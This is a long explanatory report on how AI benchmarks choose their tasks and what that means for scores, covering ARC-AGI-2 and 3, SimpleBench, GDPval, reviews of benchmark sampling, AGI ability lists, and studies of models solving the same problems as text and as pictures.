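Small specialised systems provide better evidence that a high score does not require broad ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is about 12 times o3's score in April 2025, though the model is far too small to be a useful general assistant. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the private puzzles with a system that runs offline.

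*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It used a compressed open model on four graphics processors. Several agents wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another process revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices. Much of the progress on this test may therefore come from what engineers build around a model.

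### Version 3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic idea. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go".

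They also rejected games that were too similar to each other and aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries. Early tests with AI systems influenced the design, but the paper describes no rule for dropping a game because a leading model could win it. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones and harder for both people and AI.

Ten members of the public tried each game. ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. Six or more people completed many of the games, but the minimum is low for a test of things people find easy. Suppose only one person in five can finish a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it is:

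1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 = 62%

Such a game would probably pass, and ARC Prize could then correctly describe it as solvable by people.

The scoring rewards players who need few moves. For each level:

level score = (human baseline moves / model's moves)²

The human baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't count. A model that takes twice as many moves scores 25%, and one that takes four times as many scores 6.25%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

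The baseline was originally the second-best person's number of moves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck affected this figure too much, because in at least one level an early choice could make the lowest number of moves impossible to achieve.

The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch, partly because the scoring squares the ratio of moves and gives little weight to early levels. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using between three and four times as many moves as people, would score about 0.5%. The scores still indicate very poor play, since people often finished whole games.

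Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still below 1% in May 2026, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

### How much of the gap came from the setup

A harness is the software that passes each screen to a model and sends the model's moves back to the game. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that ARC Prize's harness lowered its models' scores. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and condense older parts of a long conversation.

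ARC Prize now tests models in both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists these scores:

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
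| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At the low setting, the same model scores 80 points higher when it retains its earlier reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also required an adapter. Faisal reports that it scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike and because ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to cope with it. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people who played the games could remember their own reasoning between moves.

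The setup can't explain the whole rise, because the best score with the Standard harness is now 81.2%, compared with 0.5% for the best model at launch under similar conditions. A better harness also doesn't always help. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed using three of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without that harness.

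GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the human testers may not have been trying to save moves, because their $5 bonus for each game depended only on finishing it. At launch, models weren't told to save moves either.

The model is more efficient than people by the measure ARC Prize chose, but it cost about 27 times as much per game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

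### SimpleBench: trick questions in plain text

METR's short software items and SimpleBench both consist entirely of text, but early results on the two were very different. According to Epoch AI, SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. They test reasoning about space and time and about social situations, and some are trick questions. An invented question of this kind might describe someone who drops six marbles into a paper tube, carries it upright into the next room and adds two more, and then ask how many marbles are in the tube. Adding six and two gives the wrong answer, because a tube has no bottom and the marbles fall out.

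OpenAI's o1 got every one of METR's short items right, but o1-preview, an early version of it, scored only 41.7% on SimpleBench, according to an older version of the SimpleBench site. SimpleBench's questions are all text, so the weakness can't have come from reading pictures, clicking or moving a robot's hand. A model can answer most of METR's items by relying on familiar associations, such as the one between "credentials" and passwords, but in a trick question such an association suggests the wrong answer.

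The choice of questions also contributed to the low score. Epoch AI notes that SimpleBench's questions were meant to be relatively easy for people but still challenging for the models of the time. SimpleBench is therefore no better than METR's items as a sample of short text tasks in general. A model's success rate on everyday text questions could lie anywhere between its scores on the two tests.

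SimpleBench's early publicity overstated both how well people score and how far they outperform models. Its site once stated that English speakers could score over 90% while leading models got less than 50%. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% when they tried some of the questions.

Models then caught up. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 76.4% in November 2025, and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. On the current SimpleBench site, the claim that people outperform every model is crossed out, as are the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle. The highest published score found is 86.6%, which Tabbit's *SimpleBench* records for Claude Fable 5.1 on 8 September 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

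The human average comes from only nine people, so it is hard to say exactly when models overtook it. If those people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error on their average would be about 8 points. The true human average could then be from 76% to 91%, a range that includes both Claude Fable's 81.9% and Fable 5.1's 86.6%. This uncertainty hardly matters for o1-preview, which scored 42 points below the human average.

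### Finding weaknesses and counting them

A high average score on a broad test can hide a complete failure at one skill. In the example with 10,000 questions, the 100 that the model always misses might all require the same skill, such as reversing a list. A score of 98% wouldn't show this, but a test made from the failures would. The failure matters to someone whose work involves reversing lists, even if the skill is rare in the full set.

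ARC-AGI-1 was useful because its scores stayed low while models improved on other tests, then rose when models that reason before answering arrived. ARC-AGI-3's games also record every move alongside the model's reasoning, so researchers can look for the point where the model went wrong.

None of these tests can measure how common a weakness is. Nobody knows what share of everyday thinking resembles a game without instructions, or how often people ask questions with a hidden trick. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose 200-fold between March and November 2026, but that doesn't mean models became 200 times better at unfamiliar work. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

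Selection also affects the series as a whole. ARC Prize describes its aim as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, so when models master one version, it designs another around something they still do badly. There will be an ARC-AGI test with low scores as long as anyone can think of such a task, even if few are left. How long models take to master each version is more informative. It took about 16 months for a model to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

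ARC Prize plans to release the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas, so people may not find them easy.

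## How benchmark makers choose tasks, and what representative sampling requires

ARC Prize looks for tasks that models still fail, and METR wrote its short items to tell much weaker models apart. Many benchmark makers instead use whatever tasks are easy to get, which is called convenience sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that about 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling.

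### What 445 benchmark papers did

The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts checked those 522 by hand and kept 445. In a trial on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected one of the nine that people would have kept.

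The experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, such as what ability the benchmark claims to measure, where its items came from and how it scores answers. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers. Their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing 76% of the time, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

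| How the makers chose items | Used at all | Only method used |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a range of tasks and pick items from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep items that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: use data that is readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define a range of tasks and draw items by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Reuse was common too. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks took items from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% took them from human exams or other existing sources. (Their recommendations give lower figures in places, 27.0% for convenience sampling and 38.2% for all reuse, which don't fit their own results.)

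An exam written for people can be a poor sample even of its own subject. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but about half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 32.4% compared models with people, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also covers only text and pictures, so it doesn't show how the makers of speech, video or robot tests choose their tasks.

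Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling. Stratified sampling divides tasks into types and draws from each, which matters when a type is rare but important, as the easy boards were in Bhatia's 15 puzzle.

### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Part of this is representative sampling, which psychologists call content validity. It requires the test items to cover everything important in the ability. A written test of emotional intelligence lacks content validity if no item requires noticing an emotion. A test can also lack construct validity because it measures something extra. For example, a model that could otherwise answer correctly may lose marks because it can't produce the required format. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 21.1% required structured answers of some kind.

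The review makes eight recommendations to benchmark makers. They should define the ability they are testing and state what they leave out, control for unrelated skills, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have already seen the answers, report uncertainty, study the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. One suggested control is to test the unrelated skills separately, as Rim and colleagues did with the arithmetic in block counting.

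Researchers can also use a benchmark's results to check whether it measures the capability it is labeled with. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree less with those from a knowledge benchmark. But rankings often agreed about as well between benchmarks with different capability labels as between benchmarks with the same label.

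Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked which of them is strong, though the passage gives no way to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings matched those of reasoning benchmarks better than those of other bias benchmarks.

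Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. A model that is better at everything will rank highly on every test, whatever the tests measure. Rankings also don't show how high the scores are. A vision test and a text test could put all 53 models in the same order even if every model scored above 95% on text and below 50% on vision, so these results are not evidence against jagged capability.

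In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make the more basic objection that a finite set of data can't measure "general" vision or language understanding, for the same reason that no museum can hold everything. The comparison and the title come from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

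Their two main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists built for another purpose. About 45% of its images came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. For GLUE, the developers informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They filtered these mainly for practical reasons, such as licences and awkward formats, and dropped tasks on which models had too little room to improve. That last rule lowers current models' scores, much as adversarial filtering does, but it removes whole tasks instead of single questions.

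Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to measure specific, clearly described tasks, and they suggest other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for studying broader abilities. They don't think adding more tasks would help. Their argument is strong against a score for "understanding", because nobody can list what such a score should cover, but weaker against a claim about a population of tasks that someone can list, such as the tasks accountants do. A sample can represent those tasks, provided people agree how much each kind should count.

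### How the mix of tasks sets the score

If a benchmark contains several types of task, its overall score is:

score = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + s₃ × r₃ + …

Here, s is a type's share of the items, r is the model's success rate on that type, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of quick text choices, 90% of visual tasks, 70% of social tasks and 40% of physical tasks. These rates and the shares in the table are invented.

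| Mix of tasks | Text | Visual | Social | Physical | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| An office worker's day | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 91% |
| Equal shares, nothing physical | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 86% |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| A care worker's day | 10% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 67% |

The model is the same in every row. Equal shares are not neutral, because they imply that catching cups matters as much as choosing file names. Someone could instead weight tasks by how often people do them, how long they spend on them, what employers pay for them or how much harm a mistake causes. These methods can produce very different weights. For example, a driver recognises thousands of ordinary objects for every emergency stop, but the stop matters far more than any one of them. The right shares depend on how the reader wants to use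 the score.

Testing more items does not settle that judgment. With 100 items of each type, the margin of error on the 75% score would be about 3.6 percentage points, but moving a tenth of the total weight from text to physical tasks would lower the score by 5.9 points, however many items the test had. A benchmark maker can avoid some of the dispute by publishing the success rate for each type, so readers can apply their own weights.

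The same problem occurs within each type of task. A 90% success rate on visual tasks is also an average, and it would fall if the test contained more counting and less recognition of ordinary objects.

### Sampling from real work

One way to choose the shares is to start from what people do. The US Department of Labor maintains O\*NET, a database that describes the work in each occupation. The version used in *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) has 18,797 task statements, most with ratings of how important the task is to the job.

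*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with O\*NET and US employment figures. The benchmarks concentrated on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Physical tasks therefore can't explain why these fields have so few examples. The researchers think convenience explains much of the shortage, because developers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check.

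GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, tries to correct this by choosing occupations before tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe the steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output.
2. In each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay, counting only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. This gave 44 occupations.
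3. They recruited professionals, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into tasks and match each one to O\*NET.
4. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times.

GDPval's full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, a choice that gives small occupations the same weight as large ones. Of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared, none covered more fields of work than GDPval, which covered only 47.8% of those fields.

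An expert scores a model by comparing its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time on a public set of 220 tasks. In later results from OpenAI, the top model reached about 74%. These figures count ties as successes, but the default chart on Epoch AI's page for the benchmark shows only wins.

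Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks newer models against each other on GDPval's tasks. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. The scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score at 1,600 and has no human reference point, so it can't show how far the leaders are ahead of professionals or behind them.

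GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on private data, specialised company software, unwritten knowledge or talking to other people, so it can include a nurse's reports but not calming a frightened patient. It also supplies background that an employee would normally have to find. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The public set covers 208 O\*NET tasks, about 14% of those listed for its occupations and about 1% of the whole database.

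*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another benchmark based on O\*NET, has a similar limit. It covers 55 areas of work, but includes only computer tasks that require expertise and produce results that can be checked objectively. A benchmark that starts from a representative list of occupations can still be selective if its makers drop the tasks they can't easily present or grade.

Some benchmark makers choose not to represent the whole economy. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis calls it a mistake to choose fields by their share of economic output or from O\*NET. The firm expects most early revenue from advanced AI to come from a few valuable fields, so it chose 11, including chip design, law and cybersecurity, and excluded government and real estate. This selection makes sense for an investor asking where the best models will earn money, but it would be a poor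 way to measure what AI can do across ordinary jobs.

### Covering a list of human abilities

The other approach starts from human mental abilities instead of the labour market. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification based on decades of psychological testing. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score.

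On the website for *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5 did well on tasks that required only knowledge but very badly at storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, so their totals can't be used to estimate how current systems would score.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out an advantage of taking the list from existing theory, which is that nobody can quietly narrow it after seeing which parts a model fails. But researchers still decide which parts of the theory to use. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with an earlier list of 16 and finds that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, so touch and the control of movement do not count toward their total.

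*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the total weight, on the view that the body is central to human thinking. If the text, visual and social tasks share the other half, the invented success rates above give a score of 63%. Leaving out physical tasks gives 86%. Two schemes based on the same theory can therefore differ by 23 points on the same model.

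Averaging can also let excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories deserves nine points towards general intelligence for its speed. If the invented model failed every physical task, its equal-shares score would still be about 65%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four rates and takes the fourth root, would be zero. Zero is a better score for a job that needs all four abilities, but it is too harsh for one that needs only text.

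Google DeepMind's framework does not use a single total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Generation includes movement as well as speech and text, so the list covers some physical skills.

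Under the framework, researchers would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plot where the system falls among those people. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI. The framework treats response speed, creativity and a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, as separate matters.

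The paper contains no results for real models. It profiles three hypothetical systems instead, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties. Burnell and colleagues name attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition as large gaps, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

Ranking a model against a range of people works well for difficult tasks but can mislead on easy ones. If most adults get every item right, a model that gets 98% right will rank near the bottom, even though it rarely fails. If most adults score 20% on a hard test, a model can rank near the top with 40%. Readers need the raw success rate as well as the ranking.

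Sampling tasks from real work and testing a range of abilities also have different weaknesses. A failed GDPval task may involve reading, planning and calculation at once, so researchers can't tell from the score alone which of them went wrong. Testing a single faculty can locate the weakness, but a model may pass every separate test and still fail when it has to combine the skills, as Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did with spoken remarks. Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition partly to test such combinations, and say that anyone deploying a system still needs to test it on the actual job.

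### What it costs and who can grade it

Realistic work takes a long time to grade. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating one model required about 2,000 hours of professional time.

They also trained an AI grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which two experts agreed with each other. But the grader can't handle every task, so if other researchers use it to save money, the tasks it can't grade will drop out of their results. AI graders may also add their own biases. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether a language model graded them, and found that a shared grading method predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

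Checking for an exact answer takes less work than judging an open-ended one, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the Oxford-led review used exact matching at least partly. This method suits arithmetic and file names, but several replies to a crying colleague may be good, so the benchmark maker has to simplify that task to a list of options or leave it out. Exact matching therefore favours the kinds of short task on which models are already strongest.

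Cost is a weaker excuse when the tasks are short and use text or pictures. Four people attempting 400 one-minute tasks each would need about 27 hours combined, far less than it takes to grade a single model on GDPval. Physical tasks cost more because someone has to supply and reset the equipment.

### No census of tasks that take seconds

Benchmark makers have no list of seconds-long tasks to sample from. O\*NET covers only paid work, so it omits recognising a friend across the street, and the tasks it lists are much too broad. One of them, preparing adjusting entries for a company's accounts, may involve hundreds of quick acts of reading, comparing and clicking. GDPval excludes short tasks almost by design. Its automatic screening flagged submissions that looked like five minutes of work, and the shortest task in the full set takes 15 minutes.

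Researchers could try to build a list of tasks people do by contacting volunteers at random moments and asking what they had just done. People would probably mention the message they were writing but forget that they had also stepped around a chair. Head-mounted cameras would record them stepping around the chair, but would miss tasks like adding numbers in their heads.

The researchers would also have to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose someone reads 20 short messages and spends 40 seconds wiping up a spill. If wiping up the spill counts as one task, physical tasks make up about 5% of the list, and a model with the invented success rates for text and physical tasks scores 96%. If each of 20 two-second wiping movements counts as a task, physical tasks make up half of the list, and the same model scores about 70%.

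## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody has a list of quick tasks to sample from, so the next best approach is to compare existing tests and see which of their features go with high scores. In the table's last column, "up" means the choice of tasks probably raised models' scores relative to quick tasks in general, and "down" means it probably lowered them.

| Test | Input | Who chose the items, and how | People | Best model result | Selection bias |
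|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's short software items | Text | METR staff wrote single-step questions without running models on them | 95% of attempts | 100%, early 2025 | Up |
| Emotional intelligence tests | Text | Psychologists wrote them for people | 56% | 81% (average of six models), 2025 | Up |
| SimpleBench | Text | Its makers wrote questions, some with tricks, to challenge models | 83.7% | 86.6%, September 2026 | Down |
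| ARC-AGI-3 | Grid games | ARC Prize built games around abilities models lacked, and at least two of ten people had to finish each | Baseline, set at 100% | 0.5%, March 2026; 100%, November 2026 | Down |
| Humanity's First Exam | Text and pictures | Google DeepMind kept questions that a model had missed and three of four people had solved | 90.8% | 97.8%, November 2026 | Down |
| HumanSightBench | Pictures | ByteDance researchers kept questions that three people solved, then removed those that models found easy | Near 100% by design | 65.6% in three tries, November 2026 | Down |
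| Spatial-IQ | Pictures | A simulator drew the stacks, in sizes adjusted after trials on models | 82.1% | 17.7%, 2026 | Small |
| OSWorld | Screenshots and text | Researchers took tasks from tutorials and forums | 72.4% | 90.2%, August 2026 | Unclear |
| Spoken conversations | Sound | Researchers wrote replies to suit different tones of voice | 90% | 54.5%, 2026 | Unclear |
| Butter-Bench | Photos and a map | Andon Labs chose one errand and five tests of its parts | 95% | 40%, 2025 | Unclear |
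| Simulated humanoid | Robot cameras | Artificial Analysis chose ten tasks | No score | 61%, November 2026 | Unclear |
| Factory bracket picking | Robot cameras | The companies chose one job and trained the robot for it | No score | 96%, November 2026 | Up |

Selection against models did not keep scores low for long. Models now score above 85% on three of the four tests marked "down". The lowest of the newest results listed for each test comes from Spatial-IQ, which did not select individual pictures based on model failures. The form of the input is a better guide to these newest results, since all those below 80% come from tests with pictures, sound or a robot. Some of these results are from older models, though, which explains part of the pattern.

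### Filters that recur

The most obvious filter is that the tasks are presented as text. This is true of METR's short items and the written emotion tests, where the writer has already put a situation into words. SimpleBench is also presented as text, but early models did badly on it, so text does not guarantee a high score.

Almost all the cases use automatic scoring. METR's items, OSWorld, ARC-AGI and SimpleBench are scored with an answer key or a program. In Humanity's First Exam and HumanSightBench, a language model compares each answer with a key. All these methods favour tasks with one checkable result.

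Several test makers remove items that people fail. METR dropped five of 71 questions for this reason, and Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 of 315 question families. They then removed another 115 families for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers. Removing items that people fail raises the human baseline and usually makes the gap between people and models look wider.

Test makers also prefer items that separate the models they want to compare, and this preference can make a test easy or hard. METR wanted to separate GPT-2 from GPT-3, so its short items are trivial for 2025 models. Kelly and colleagues wanted to separate 2026 models, so they looked for questions that those models might miss. Su and colleagues removed easy questions and also added some question types because they had seen models fail at them.

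METR and Scholl both warn about training models on whatever can be scored, which affects a test after it is finished. Such training could explain the rise in OSWorld scores from 12% to 90%, but so could a general improvement in models. The block-counting experiment is more direct evidence, since training on that one task raised a model's score from 2.9% to 62.6%.

### Testing three explanations

If selection alone explains the gap between tests, the gap should disappear when researchers match the types of task, but if models' abilities are really uneven, it should remain. If the problem is unreliability, failures should be scattered across all types of task.

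Selection can produce a large gap even among text tasks: o1 scored 100% on METR's items, while o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench.

In Humanity's First Exam, the same researchers applied the same rules to text and picture questions, so the two types can be compared without a difference in selection rules. The nine best models got all 16 attempts right on 83% to 97% of text families but only 64% to 89% of families with pictures. The rules probably made this gap smaller. If models were already better at text, requiring at least one failure would have removed more of the text questions and left only the harder ones.

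The gap varies greatly between models. It was 8.0 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.4 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on this test, varied little across question types, scoring 98.3% on mathematics and rule-following and between 88.9% and 90.2% on reasoning, spatial and visual questions.

Failures are more concentrated in particular tasks than unreliability alone would predict. All eight models that Su and colleagues tested did worst in the category that includes counting, with scores from 11.6% to 31.7%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only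 on the task's length. A model's success therefore depends a lot on the particular task, even among tasks that take people equally long.

Some failures are slips. Kelly and colleagues identified 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in an easy text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different final answer. The smallest models accounted for 111 of the 132 cases, so such mistakes are much less of a problem for the strongest models.

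### The same problem as text and as a picture

The cleanest way to remove selection bias is to give a model the same problem in two forms. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) did this with 100 computer-generated mazes in *From Pixels to BFS*. The model received each maze either as a picture or as a correct text grid, with symbols marking the start, goal, walls and traps. It had to say whether a route existed and, if so, list every move of a shortest one.

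| Problem | Model | As text | As a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 31% |
| Mazes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 2% |
| Easiest spatial puzzles | Qwen3-VL-32B | about 35% | about 12% |

Both maze comparisons use the same low reasoning setting. The paper's own comparison for Sonnet instead uses the model's 6% score on pictures without reasoning. The puzzle scores come from *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026). At the next difficulty level, the model scored near zero with pictures but still above 10% with text.

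Selection cannot explain these differences, because the problems are identical. The Claude models could search a maze but often misread the picture. Opus 4.6, for example, described an empty 5 by 5 maze as 7 by 7.

Not all vision-language models have this weakness. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the same mazes from pictures, though only 15% with its reasoning switched off. Wherever Rodríguez Salgado could see a model's working, the model had turned the picture into a written grid and then tried routes one step at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when told not to. GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten larger mazes, partly because it ran out of space to write. The paper assumes that people trace such mazes in seconds, but nobody timed people doing it.

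Models can also do worse when the picture contains only words. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) presents the same questions as ordinary text and as images of that text. NEO-9B-SFT scored 31.0 points lower on the images, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL scored only 0.3 lower. Both models are small, so their size does not explain the difference.

Models sometimes fail problems shown as images even when they can read them. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), every model tested did worse on problems shown as images, although the models could copy out the text and solve the problems from it. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) suggests this happens because models are far less likely to reason step by step when a question arrives as an image. Training a model on images paired with the reasoning it had written for the text versions narrowed the gap. A low score on an image test can therefore reflect a lack of step-by-step reasoning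 as well as poor perception.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words in a question with pictures. Replacing one word lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing more brought the loss to around 20. To check whether extra images alone were distracting, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score.

Two tasks that seem to people to require the same skill may involve different processes inside a model. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared tasks such as counting the bananas in a list of words and counting them in an image. The models were less accurate with images, and on average only 18% of the components they used were common to both versions. A model that can count in text may therefore lack a general ability to count.

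Jin and colleagues split mathematical and logical problems into steps that require looking at the picture and steps that do not. Models scored about 20% lower on the visual steps. This result is weaker evidence than that from the maze experiment, because the visual steps may simply have been harder.

Models can also fail picture tasks because of faulty reasoning. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) describes a test in which a model sees one picture that fits an unknown concept and several that don't. The model has to work out which feature matters, such as the animal's shape or surface texture, and apply that to new pictures. Many smaller models failed even when they were given the correct features instead of having to find them in the pictures. Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4% from the pictures alone, where guessing gives 50%. Lin found both kinds of error when models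 explained their answers to spatial puzzles. Of 116 wrong responses, 72 involved misreading the picture and 41 involved a faulty procedure.

A picture is sometimes easier for a model to use than text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro played the opening level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. Given the board as 4,096 numbers, the model ran out of moves before solving the level. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. When a program first worked out how the objects on the board were related, it needed only six, compared with about ten for people. The researchers tried each version only once, so the exact figures mean little. But a maze of at most 13 by 13 symbols is much easier to follow as text than a board of 64 by 64 numbers, and the model did best when a program had already done most of the interpretation.

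### Does human difficulty predict model difficulty?

METR's software tasks are usually harder for models when they take people longer. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from models' results and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. However, Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship almost disappears for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was barely harder for models than a three-minute one. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

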